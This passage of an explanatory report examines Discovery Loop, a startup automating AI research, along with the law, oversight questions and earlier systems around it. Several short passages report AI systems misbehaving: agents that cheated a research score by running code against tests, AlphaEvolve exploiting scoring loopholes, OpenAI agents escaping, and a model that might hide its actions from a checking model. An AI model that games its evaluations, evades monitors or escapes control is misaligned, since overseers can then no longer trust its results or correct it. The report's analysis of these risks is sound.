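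Ro Khanna, another Democratic congressman, has his own bill, which Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes as broad AI legislation that includes a temporary ban on recursive AI. A temporary ban fits the worry about safeguards better than a permanent one because it could end when the safeguards catch up.

Congress could soon consider these proposals more seriously, because Democrats take control of both houses in January (Parekh, 2026). President Trump could still veto any bill that passed. As of early December, none of the proposals legally restricted Discovery Loop.

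### What the founders have said about safety

Since the launch, the founders have presented speed mostly as a benefit. They write on the company's website that they want their systems to be "a deeply positive, empowering force for humanity". Dean wrote in December that the company wants people everywhere to benefit from scientific and technical progress "much faster". Neither page includes a safety policy or mentions the July letter, a waiting period or any limit on self-improvement. The website's menu lists the company's approach, mission, team, blog and jobs, but not safety. The company has no known published safety policy.

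Even supporters of pacing accept that there is a good argument for speed. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying useful research may cause similar losses, and the people who suffer them will never know that the delay was responsible.

However, a wait of 60 to 90 days is short compared with the ten years a new drug might take. Ten consecutive waits of 75 days would add up to about two years, but a medical research system wouldn't need ten new generations of itself before it could begin useful work. The founders could accept a waiting period for their machine learning research and still run their loops on chemistry every day.

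Dean discussed the risks in more detail while he was at Google. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, host Dwarkesh Patel asked about a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that people lose control of it. Dean placed himself between those who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and those who see nothing to worry about. He mentioned a paper he had co-written, *Shaping AI*. *Shaping AI* argues that people should steer AI toward uses such as education and healthcare, and away from outcomes in which computers take control. John Hennessy, now an investor in Discovery Loop, also co-wrote the paper.

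Dean called safety an engineering problem and compared it to writing software for aircraft, which is risky work with a good safety record. Patel objected that a 737 doesn't go into a box with a lot of compute and come out two years later as version 1,000. The objection is strong because aviation engineers test a design that stays mostly the same, while a self-improving system may have changed by the time its testers finish.

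Shazeer replied that analysing text seems easier than generating it, so models could check the output of other models for dangerous behaviour. That may help with many ordinary faults, but it is less reassuring if the checking model learned from the same data and has the same blind spots, or if a more capable model learns to hide what it is doing.

When Patel asked what they would want to know before letting Gemini help with AI research, Dean described a more specific safeguard. The system could explore ideas for new algorithms and collect results, but people would decide whether to add a change to the core code. He said this would let a system improve itself "with human oversight" without going "full-on self-improving". He said making such systems safe wasn't easy, but he thought it was possible.

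This is very close to the rule that many supporters of pacing want, and Discovery Loop could probably follow it. In the earlier example, a thousand automated loops complete about 470 experiments a day. If one in ten produced a change worth adopting, people would have about 47 changes a day to review, or about one per employee. Understanding the changes would be harder, especially if hundreds of small ones interact.

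It isn't clear whether the company does this. At Startup School in July, Dean treated human direction as optional. In December, he wrote that the company's infrastructure provides "complete control" over how experiments and code changes are authored, and lets it "automatically improve" its systems based on the results. A good version control system, which records each change and who or what made it, would help people review changes and reverse bad ones. But he didn't say whether a person has to approve a change before it takes effect. If the 2025 safeguard is still in place, the company could easily say so.

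### What Delaware law requires

The founders' other answer is the company's legal form, a public benefit corporation. Dean has suggested that they might not always put the company's financial interests first, and this form gives them more legal room for that than an ordinary corporation would. Discovery Loop is a Delaware corporation, so the rules for its public-benefit status are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware General Corporation Law.

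Under section 365, the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. An ordinary Delaware board can spend money on safety, but it must ultimately connect the spending to the stockholders' interests. In 2010, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that the directors of craigslist, the classified advertising company, couldn't adopt a defensive share plan just to protect the site's community culture from eBay, a minority stockholder.

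Suppose Discovery Loop's agents find a much better way to train models, and its researchers want 60 days to test it before the agents start using it. The delay would cost the company $20 million. Dean's claim is right to the extent that the directors could approve the delay because the new system might harm people outside the company, even without expecting a financial return from the testing.

But the directors could also refuse the delay, reasoning that faster research will benefit patients, that the risk seems small and that the company needs the money. Under section 365, a decision about this balance satisfies the directors' duties if they are informed, have no personal conflict of interest, and don't choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Either choice would very probably meet this standard, so the law protects founders who want to be careful but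 doesn't require them to be.

If Discovery Loop's certificate names accelerating science as its public benefit, a director could cite that as a reason to skip the delay. The interests of people affected by the company would still count, but the directors would decide how much. Anthropic's certificate, by contrast, commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

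Neither Discovery Loop's website nor Dean's December post includes the company's certificate or lists its directors. Dean's statement of the company's aim may resemble the public benefit in the certificate, but the two don't have to match. That benefit is probably not widely known, though anyone can order a copy of the certificate from the state for a fee. The certificate may not name the directors.

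Section 366 also requires the company to report to its stockholders at least once every two years. The report must describe the objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects, the standards for measuring progress, the factual results under those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met its objectives. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the report or let an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it to.

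If Discovery Loop was incorporated in August 2026, its first report is due by about August 2028. An automated loop that takes a little over two days could run about 340 times before then. The report might help investors judge whether the company takes its mission seriously, but it would come far too late to restrain self-improvement.

### Who could enforce the duty

Very few people could sue the directors over the balance. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares when they sue. Someone harmed by the company's AI might be able to sue under other laws, but not under this one. Under section 365, the directors owe members of the public no duty based on the public's interest in the public benefit.

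At a valuation of $10 billion, 2% of Discovery Loop is worth $200 million. If the earlier estimate of their stakes at that price is right, Radical and Khosla could each sue alone. At $50 billion, they would need most of the other seed investors to join them. If the investors hold agreements that haven't yet converted into shares, even all of them together might not qualify to sue. The founders and employees presumably own most of the company, but they are unlikely to sue over their own decisions.

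The investors best placed to sue would usually gain if the company moved faster. They might object if the directors gave up a lot of money for safety, but they would probably be less likely to object that the company had improved its models too quickly, unless they feared an accident that would destroy their investment. If stockholders no longer wanted the balancing duty, they could normally end the company's status as a public benefit corporation by majority vote, because Delaware dropped its two-thirds requirement in 2020.

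Anthropic and OpenAI have the same legal form but have added controls to it. In 2023, Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic is also now listed on a stock exchange, so stockholders can bring a suit if they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the price of $98.85 that Parekh reports, about 20,000 shares would be enough. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 so that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of its public benefit corporation and can remove them. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, when they make decisions on safety and security. These controls give someone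 other than the investors and managers a formal say, though they didn't stop OpenAI's agents from escaping in July. Discovery Loop hasn't announced anything similar.

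## What earlier automated research systems achieved

Limits on self-improving AI matter much more if automated loops can make real discoveries than if they only tune what people already have. Researchers have been building such loops for ten years, so there are past results to check. Le helped build the first three systems described here, and Dean worked with him on the third. All three date from 2016 to 2021, before language models could write much useful code, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do now. But they used the same cycle that Discovery Loop wants to automate, and their results show where it tends to work.

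### Neural architecture search

Designing a neural network's structure requires many choices, such as how many layers to use and how to connect them. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one network, the controller, to make these choices for other networks. The controller produced a design one choice at a time. A program then built the network, trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 photographs it hadn't trained on. High accuracy made the controller more likely to choose similar designs.

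The loop trained 12,800 networks in all, 800 at a time on 800 graphics chips. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, says the work took two weeks, which comes to about 270,000 chip-hours.

The best design misclassified 4.47% of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters, which detect small patterns, to every layer, and the error fell to 3.65%. The best comparable network designed by people had an error of 3.74%, and a version with an extra technique reached 3.46%. The new network therefore misclassified nine fewer photographs than the first, a difference that could easily be luck, and 19 more than the second.

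The controller could choose only from a fixed set of options. In one version, the height and width of each filter could each be 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and a layer could have 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. That gives 64 options for each layer and about 10²⁷ designs for a 15-layer network, before counting the connections, but all of these designs are of a kind that people had already invented.

The results for language were stronger. The same method designed a recurrent cell, the unit that an older type of language model applies to each word in turn. On a standard test of predicting text, a model using the cell lowered perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty, to 62.4, from 66.0 for the best earlier model. Zoph and Le added the cell to TensorFlow. But in 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a hand-designed model that nearly all large language models now use. A search over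 recurrent cells could not have found it, because transformers don't contain them.

Architecture search soon needed much less computing power. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) describes a search on CIFAR-10 for small building blocks that could be reused in networks for larger images. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues noted that within about two years, comparable experiments went from using hundreds of chips to using one. They added that sophisticated search methods were often only slightly better than picking designs at random. People had filled the search spaces with good designs, so almost any method could find one.

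### Evolving a learning algorithm

Real, Le and colleagues wanted to see what a search could do without such a menu. In AutoML-Zero, each candidate is a short program with three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction and learn from the correct answer. The instructions come from a list of 65 mathematical operations at roughly high-school level, such as multiplying a number by a vector. The list contains no ready-made neural network parts.

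The search begins with empty programs. In each cycle, it picks a few at random, copies the one with the highest score and makes a random change to the copy, perhaps by adding an instruction. The copy replaces the oldest program in the population. A program's score is its accuracy on easy two-way choices, such as telling cats from trucks.

Nearly all possible programs are useless. Even for fitting a simple linear formula, only about one in ten million was acceptable. The team therefore shrank the images and detected duplicate programs, which let each processor core test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The main experiments ran 10,000 processes for five days, or 1.2 million core-hours. At 2,000 programs a second, that is enough to test almost nine trillion programs.

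In an easier experiment with a shorter list of operations, the search assembled a two-layer neural network and backpropagation, the standard way networks learn from their errors. With the full list, the best program classified 84.06% of test images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network that people designed and tuned with the same amount of compute.

The search also found different techniques under different conditions. When training had to be quick, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that fell over time, but only 3 of 30 did when there was plenty of time. People already knew this technique and most of the others the search found. The technique most likely to be new appeared when the programs had to sort images into ten classes. In 24 of 30 runs, they calculated the learning rate from the average of the network's weights, and the team didn't know why.

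AutoML-Zero's programs weren't useful for serious image recognition because its operations couldn't express convolution, the technique behind the best image networks of the time. The approach became useful in practice in 2023, when Le and other Google researchers used a similar search to find an optimiser, the rule for correcting a network's weights. They started the search from a good existing rule, simplified the result, and named it Lion. Lion needs less memory than the standard rule, and Google has used it in its own products.

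### AlphaChip and its critics

A chip can contain hundreds of large components, mostly blocks of memory, and a bad arrangement lengthens the wires and delays the signals. Google researchers including Dean and Le described AlphaChip, a system that places these components one at a time on a grid, in *Nature* in June 2021. Another algorithm fits the small parts around them, and a formula scores the layout by wire length, density and congestion. The researchers first trained the system on 20 sections of Google's TPUs, using 16 graphics chips and 512 processes that collected training data. They reported that AlphaChip could match or beat human engineers' layouts in under six hours.

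Google used AlphaChip's chip layouts in its products. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in another and 25 in a third. It also describes a blind test at Google in 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied.

Outside researchers couldn't reproduce the advantage. A group that included Andrew Kahng, a chip-design expert at the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2023 that human experts and simulated annealing did better. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes many small random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it proceeds.

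Goldie and colleagues replied that Kahng's group hadn't really tested AlphaChip. They said the group had skipped the practice stage, which they compared to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, without training it on any games. They also said the group had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early and tested on older chip technology. The group answered that it couldn't repeat the practice stage because Google hadn't released the 20 TPU sections, according to Communications of the ACM.

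*Nature* investigated the paper and upheld it in September 2024. Igor Markov, a critic who worked for a company selling competing software, still maintained that none of the major concerns had been addressed, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* also announced the release of a pre-trained version of AlphaChip, which made a fairer test possible. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues trained that version for twice as long as Google suggested and added newer chip technology to the tests. Simulated annealing got the best score in 6 of 9 cases. AlphaChip did better than annealing on one measure of signal delay, also in 6 of 9 cases, but it used 24 times as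 much computing on one large design.

The score also poorly predicted the quality of the finished chip. Among 30 good layouts of one design, the rank correlation between the score and the total signal delay was 0.09, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. An automated system could therefore spend weeks improving such a score without making the chip much faster.

The revised test addresses most of Google's objections, though it still doesn't use Google's chips. Google had no reason to put bad layouts into products worth billions of dollars, so AlphaChip works well enough to be useful. But on designs that outsiders can test, there isn't good evidence that it beats methods that need less computing power.

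### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write changes to programs, whereas AutoML-Zero made changes at random. A user describes the problem and supplies a simple program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. Gemini models read some of the best programs so far and suggest edits. The evaluator runs the edited programs, and those with high scores become the starting points for more edits. Because the models were already trained on a lot of code, a few thousand suggestions can be enough.

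Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a new rule for assigning jobs to machines. Google had been using the rule for more than a year, and it continuously recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. As a rough guide to the rule's value, 0.7% of the $205 billion Alphabet expects to spend on data centres, chips and other equipment this year is about $1.4 billion, more than Discovery Loop's seed round.

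AlphaEvolve also sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which reduced the total training time by 1%. The operation must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so this is another example of Amdahl's law. Gemini models had generated the edit, so they helped to speed up the training of their own model family.

The best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. The team also tried more than 50 open problems, matching the best known answer in about 75% of them and improving on it in 20%.

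In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao, extended this work to 67 problems. They usually asked AlphaEvolve for a program that searches for a good answer, rather than the answer itself, so one slow call to a language model could start a fast search through millions of possibilities. On one easy problem, beating the published record cost only a few dollars in model use.

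Extra parallel processes found answers sooner, but they needed more model calls in total, a trade-off that Discovery Loop will also face.

Human knowledge made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. In one problem, the goal was to find the smallest set of points with a certain relationship to straight lines. Without help, AlphaEvolve found only mediocre sets. When the researchers told it that a much smaller set was possible, without explaining how to build one, it quickly found sets close to that size and eventually matched it. Nobody can give that hint in new research. AlphaEvolve also did better with expert users. It sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring.

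With AlphaEvolve, people defined what would count as a solution instead of writing it themselves. Setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with the system, found that experts spent many months adjusting their goals and constraints to steer it towards valid solutions.

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve was excellent at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found time to work out. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed deep new insights.

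Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since cut one kind of DNA-reading error by 30% and produced quantum computer circuits with a tenth of the previous error. AlphaEvolve also proposed a circuit that Google built into its next TPUs, which Dean, then at Google, described as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies".

Other teams have copied AlphaEvolve's method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. This is a concern for Discovery Loop's investors because it suggests that competitors can soon reproduce a good experimental loop.

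Four such open systems provide the best evidence on discovery and tuning. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs on mathematics and programming problems and classified every edit. The most common kind was tuning, which changes a number but not the method. Structural edits were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

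Most attempts did not lead to a better program. In a typical run of 100 rounds, the best program was only four to six edits from the starting one. High scores could also be misleading. On one programming problem, a system improved its visible score but lost 1,610 rating points on a hidden test, while another gained 1,606 points on the same test. These systems can find new methods, but they mostly do tuning.

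### The AI Scientist

People choose the problems AlphaEvolve works on, but The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in August 2024, chooses its own within a broad topic. *AutoTrainess* (2026), a paper on models that train other models, describes it as an open-ended loop that proposes ideas, runs experiments, analyses the results and drafts papers. The first version started from small machine learning programs that people had written, and each paper cost about $15 to produce. A second version, released in April 2025, didn't need those programs and explored many lines of experiment in parallel.

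With the organisers' permission, Sakana submitted three of the second version's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One paper, about a training method that hadn't worked, received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

Passing peer review was an achievement, but workshops accept most submissions, and Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger batch. The staff judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

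The main outside evaluation was harsher. Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart tested the first version and found that 5 of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The system also labelled well-known techniques as new. Current models write far better code, so the failure rate is out of date. But the skill this system needed most was judging which ideas are new and worth testing.

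### Agents as machine learning researchers in 2026

*Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, an April 2026 paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the closest test so far of Discovery Loop's plan. The team gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, which are often wrong. The problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

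The score was the share of the gap between the two models that a method closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak answers} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

Each agent had its own workspace and could propose ideas, run experiments and share its findings with the others. Two human researchers first spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap by refining known methods. The agents then worked for five more days, about 800 hours combined, and recovered 97%. The project cost around $18,000, so Discovery Loop's seed round could fund more than 60,000 projects of that size.

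The agents did much more than tune the methods the researchers had tried. Their best method also transferred to new problems, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But when the team tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's normal training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement, which supports the sceptics' doubts about small experiments.

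Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and used it instead of the weak model's answers. Another ran code against the tests to get the correct results. The researchers detected and excluded these tricks, but a company with thousands of agents would need to do this automatically.

Agents have done worse when the work had no clear score. Sceptics point to Kapoor and colleagues' tests of open-ended research, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced. This difference fits the founders' emphasis on measurable outcomes, but it also means that their best evidence comes from problems that people have already made measurable.

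According to *MLExpert* (2026), earlier systems such as AIDE and MLE-STAR put a general model inside a search procedure, while newer ones train the model on the results of its own experiments. Most of the newer projects still train the model for single steps in a process that people organise. Anthropic's estimate that AI leads 26% of its research and development shows how far agents have spread, but not how original the results are.

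### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics provides good evidence that automated search can produce new knowledge. In 2025, Georgiev and colleagues reported a construction that AlphaEvolve found and a second Google system proved correct. A third translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The construction slightly improved a known bound.

In 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had also helped mathematicians like Tao solve problems posed by Paul Erdős. These results support the founders' claim that a loop with a measurable outcome can find something new. The doubt Georgiev and colleagues expressed about deep insights applied to AlphaEvolve in 2025 and isn't evidence of a lasting limit on AI.

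Proofs are less direct evidence for the founders' method than mathematical constructions are. A proof checker can verify whether a proof is complete, but it doesn't provide a score that thousands of parallel experiments could gradually improve. Success therefore depends more on the model's reasoning than on the number of attempts.

Checking a proof is also exact, so when Lean accepts one, nobody needs to repeat the check to rule out luck. Almost every experiment has some noise, and machine learning falls somewhere between proof checking and a typical experiment.

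The comparison doesn't hold for laboratory science, where a measurement can depend on the equipment or on who prepared the sample. Speed matters as much as accuracy. If one candidate in ten million were good, as in AutoML-Zero's simplest task, a processor core testing 2,000 a second would find one in about an hour and a half. A robotic laboratory testing 1,000 a day at random would need about 27 years. Chemists and AI can both do much better than random search, but they need good ideas before they start testing.

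### Inside and beyond the space that people designed

The table sorts the main results by whether they were already among the options that people had laid out.

| System | What people set in advance | Main result | Inside or beyond that space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search | The kind of network and a menu for each layer | Networks about as good as the best human designs, or slightly better | Inside |
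| AlphaChip | The grid, the components and the scoring formula | Layouts that Google used in its chips | Inside |
| AutoML-Zero | Basic operations and simple tasks | Mostly techniques that people already knew | Beyond the usual menus, but not beyond known methods |
| AlphaEvolve at Google | The problem, a starting program and the evaluator | Faster code and better use of machines | Mostly inside |
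| AlphaEvolve in mathematics | The problem and the evaluator | Some new constructions, including the 48-multiplication method | Beyond in a minority of cases |
| The AI Scientist | A broad topic | One paper of workshop standard | Beyond, but with weak results |
| Anthropic's agents | The question and the score | A method far better than the researchers' own on small models | Beyond, though without a clear gain on a large model |

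The most profitable results so far have come from searching within a predefined space. A better rule for assigning computing jobs can be worth more than a billion dollars to a company of Google's size, even though it isn't a scientific breakthrough. Discovery Loop could build a good business on tuning alone, especially if it finds customers with large computing bills.

As language models have improved, automated research systems have more often found results outside the search space people defined. In 2016, people had to specify every option the search could try. By 2026, they could specify a question and a way to score answers, and let agents invent the method. The founders are right that much more of the research loop can now run without people. But people chose the question for every system except the AI Scientist, and choosing good questions was one of its weakest skills.

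## What the company had reported by December 2026

Discovery Loop was seventeen weeks old when Dean published *Our Seed Round* on December 2, 2026. Most of the public information about the company's work comes from that post and from a talk he gave at Stanford that autumn.

Dean writes that within several days of the launch, the company had organised its work around custom software: a version control system, a distributed file system, a cluster scheduler and a coding harness. It isn't clear whether the team had finished first versions by then or only started on them. Stanciuc thinks Dean means the tools already existed. That seems possible for rough versions, since coding agents could have written much of the code. Dean hasn't described the designs, so the tools can be compared with the systems he and Ghemawat built at Google only by their purpose.

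### Version control

Version control systems let programmers work on separate copies of the code, then merge their changes into a shared version. Git, the most widely used system, works well for human teams partly because people change code slowly.

Suppose 1,000 agents each finish one change an hour, and the tests for a change take ten minutes. If each change has to pass the tests on top of the one before it, the agents can merge only six changes an hour. Testing changes in batches helps, but one bad change then delays its whole batch.

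Most experimental changes should never reach the shared version. If agents try 40 learning-rate schedules, the company will keep at most one, but it needs a record of the other 39 so that no agent wastes compute on them again. Git can store all 40, but it slows down with very many variants and has no built-in way to link a version of the code to an experiment's result.

Google has dealt with this problem among human engineers. They keep most of their code in one shared repository, where each part has owners who must approve any change to it. Google first kept this code in Perforce, a commercial system, and later built its own, Piper, which ran first on BigTable and then on Spanner, two databases that Dean and Ghemawat helped build. In *Software Engineering Advice from Building Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, Dean also lists fast searching of source code among his past projects. Discovery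 Loop can't simply copy Google's approval rules, because human owners couldn't read 1,000 changes an hour.

### The file system

A distributed file system makes the disks of many machines work like one large disk. The obvious model is the Google File System, which Ghemawat designed with Howard Gobioff and Shun-Tak Leung. Dean isn't an author of the paper, as *The Jeff Dean Canon* (2026) points out, though people often credit him too.

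In slides from a talk, Dean (2013) explains that the system cuts each file into chunks, typically of 64 megabytes, and usually keeps every chunk on three machines. A master machine keeps a list of where each chunk is stored. Data moves directly between the machines that store it and the programs that need it, so the master doesn't have to handle all the traffic.

A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes, or a little over 300 chunks. If 1,000 experiments each save a model of that size every hour, the system has to write 60 terabytes an hour, counting all three copies. The old design suits this kind of work well.

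Small files would cause more trouble. If 1,000 agents each have their own copy of a codebase with 50,000 files, one master would struggle to keep track of the resulting 50 million files, nearly all of them duplicates. In the original paper's abstract, which *some of my favorite technical papers* quotes, the largest cluster had over a thousand machines and hundreds of programs using it at once. A company of 43 people could easily have more agents than that. The Google File System already had part of the remedy, because it could quickly copy a set of files by letting both copies share the same chunks until a program changed one.

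Dean's slides also help explain how a small team could build such a system quickly. Some of the people working on Google's search index built the file system for their own use, and they started by identifying the minimum features they needed. Discovery Loop is in a similar position because it doesn't yet have to support anyone else's software.

### The scheduler

A cluster scheduler decides which job runs on which chips, and when. Existing schedulers like Slurm and Kubernetes can manage thousands of machines, but they mostly rely on people to submit sensible jobs. Agents can submit enough jobs to fill any queue. If each experiment needs eight chips, a cluster of 1,000 chips can run 125 experiments at once. If 1,000 agents submit one experiment each, 875 have to wait.

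The order of the queue then determines which ideas the company tests first. One result may also make a hundred waiting experiments pointless. A scheduler could cancel them if it had a record of what each experiment is for, but an ordinary scheduler receives only the resource request, such as one for eight chips.

A good scheduler would also cut the time between experiments. DeepTech's *Jeff Dean对话李飞飞* (2026), a Chinese report on the Stanford event, gives Dean's example of an experiment that ends at two in the morning. A researcher might not look at the result until eight, but an automated system can analyse it and start the next experiment immediately.

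This piece resembles MapReduce the most. A MapReduce master divides a calculation into small tasks, gives them to idle machines and reruns the tasks of any machine that fails. Near the end, it starts second copies of the slowest tasks and uses whichever copy finishes first. Discovery Loop could run forty learning-rate schedules in much the same way. Unlike a MapReduce calculation, which has a fixed set of tasks, an experimental loop keeps creating new tasks from its results.

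### The harness

A coding harness is the software that lets a model read files, edit code, run commands and use the output. Most harnesses serve one programmer directing one or a few agents. If a thousand agents worked in separate harnesses, many would try the same obvious idea without finding out that it had already failed for others.

Dean describes the company's harness as "organized around collaboration" but doesn't explain who collaborates with whom. According to DeepTech, he said at Stanford that the company's agent framework supports researchers and AI working together, and that the company was exploring how the system could build up experience from earlier experiments. He also said that researchers can now describe a goal to such a system in ordinary language.

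Nothing Dean and Ghemawat built at Google closely matches this. MapReduce had a similar division of labour, in which programmers wrote two short functions and left the rest to the system. The two often wrote code at the same computer, according to Communications of the ACM's *Q&A*, but that habit probably doesn't help much with coordinating a thousand agents.

The infrastructure is still the most believable part of the company's account, because few people have more experience with such systems than its founders. However, 43 people now have to maintain software that other companies rent or download, and a fault in the file system could spoil thousands of experiments before anyone noticed.

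### Five thousand loops

Dean writes that by December 2 the company had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, which agents used to work on its models, its infrastructure and "subproblems for future directions". He doesn't define a loop, which could be one pass from proposal to result or a long search containing many experiments. Zoph and Le's 2016 architecture search would count as 12,800 loops under the first definition and one under the second.

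August 5 to December 2 is 119 days, so 5,000 loops comes to about 42 a day. The recent rate was probably higher, because the company spent its first weeks hiring and building tools. On its website, Discovery Loop's *Continuous Exploration*, the company aims for "the parallel execution of thousands of experiments". A running total can't be compared directly with that aim, because it doesn't show how many loops ran at the same time. The missing quantity is the length of a loop:

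$$\text{average number running at once} = \text{loops per day} \times \text{average length in days}$$

| Average length of a loop | Average number running at once, at 42 a day |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 |
| 12 hours | 21 |
| 2.1 days, as in the learning-rate example | 88 |
| 24 days | about 1,000 |

DeepTech reported on November 6 that Dean had said at Stanford that about 20 automated improvement loops were running. If that number was typical of the whole period, and "loop" meant the same thing in both statements, the average loop lasted between 11 and 12 hours. That is long enough for several small experiments but far too short to train a large model.

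However, the 20 could also have been long-running projects, each of which had started a couple of hundred of the loops Dean counted in December. Each loop may also run many experiments in parallel. If each ran 50, 20 loops would run a thousand experiments at once. The two numbers therefore don't show whether the company has reached its aim or is still far from it.

The share of loops that succeeded matters more than the total. If 1% produced a lasting improvement, the company has 50 improvements, and if 20% did, it has 1,000. If each one cut the cost of training by 0.1% and they all worked together, 50 would save about 5% and 1,000 would save 63%. The count would be much more informative if the company also reported how many changes it had adopted, how much each one helped on a fresh test, and how much compute all the loops had used, including the failures.

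It would also help to know how many of the loops made the system itself better at research. Fei-Fei Li, who interviewed Dean at Stanford, complained that Silicon Valley uses "recursive self-improvement" too loosely. Dean distinguished it from ordinary self-improvement with the example of an AI that tries many networks for reading MRI scans. The scan-reading network gets better, but the AI proposing the designs doesn't, so the process isn't recursive.

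By that standard, a loop that improves the company's scheduler is at most a weak case, since it lets the agents run more experiments but doesn't make them better at choosing which to run. A loop that improves one of the company's own models counts only if that model then helps run later loops. Dean writes of "our models", so the company presumably trains some, but he doesn't identify the models its agents run on.

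### Ten times the productivity

Dean's boldest claim is that, "based on various metrics", the company is "at least 10x as productive per person as what we have seen elsewhere". That would mean its 43 people do the work of at least 430 people elsewhere. He doesn't name the metrics or the comparison group.

The choice of metric could change the answer completely. Agents can easily multiply the number of experiments or code changes per person by ten, because they are built to produce both in large numbers. Useful results may grow much less. Demirer and colleagues found that a 180% rise in coding activity came with only a 30% rise in software releases.

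"Elsewhere" is presumably Google, where the founders spent most of their careers, and that comparison would favor a new company. Many Google engineers maintain products with billions of users, answer to lawyers and security reviewers, and work with decades-old code. Discovery Loop has none of these burdens yet. It also chose its staff from thousands of applicants, so they would probably be more productive than average even without automated loops.

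The comparison also has to account for compute, because Dean said in July that the goal was to maximise discoveries per unit of compute. A team that gets ten times as much done per person but uses twenty times as much compute per person is half as productive by that standard.

At Stanford, Dean described raising the productivity of experts by 20 to 50 times as a long-term goal. The December figure probably measures the company's own engineering, while the goal is about what experts in other fields could do with the finished system. If Dean was using the same measure both times, the company had got halfway to the lower end of the goal in under four months.

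METR's estimate is better defined. It found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, according to DeepTech. Readers can dispute the measure, but they know what it compares and how uncertain it is. Discovery Loop could produce a similarly well-defined number by giving the same engineers comparable tasks with and without the automated system, fixing the compute budget, and having someone else judge the results.

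Some gain in productivity is very likely, because good engineers with plenty of chips, modern agents and no old products to maintain should get far more done per person than a typical research department. But the tenfold figure isn't usable evidence of how much of that gain comes from the loops.

### Experiments on the scale of larger organisations

Dean also writes that the company is "running experiments at a scale on par with much larger organizations". "Scale" could mean the number of experiments, their size or the total compute, and he doesn't name any of the larger organisations.

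The earlier cost example shows how wide the range is. If each of the 5,000 loops used eight chips for two days, they would have kept about 670 chips busy since the launch and cost roughly $6 million, which a well-funded university could manage. If each used 800 chips, they would have needed 67,000 chips and about $580 million. That is nearly half the seed round, and only a few companies in the world could afford it.

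The claim is plausible if "larger" refers to staff, because a company can buy compute much faster than it can hire. It would then be evidence of how much money the company has and how well its scheduler works. The company could settle most of the question by reporting its total chip-hours and the size of its largest experiment. The size matters because improvements found in small models often fail to carry over to big ones.

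### Early results, products and publications

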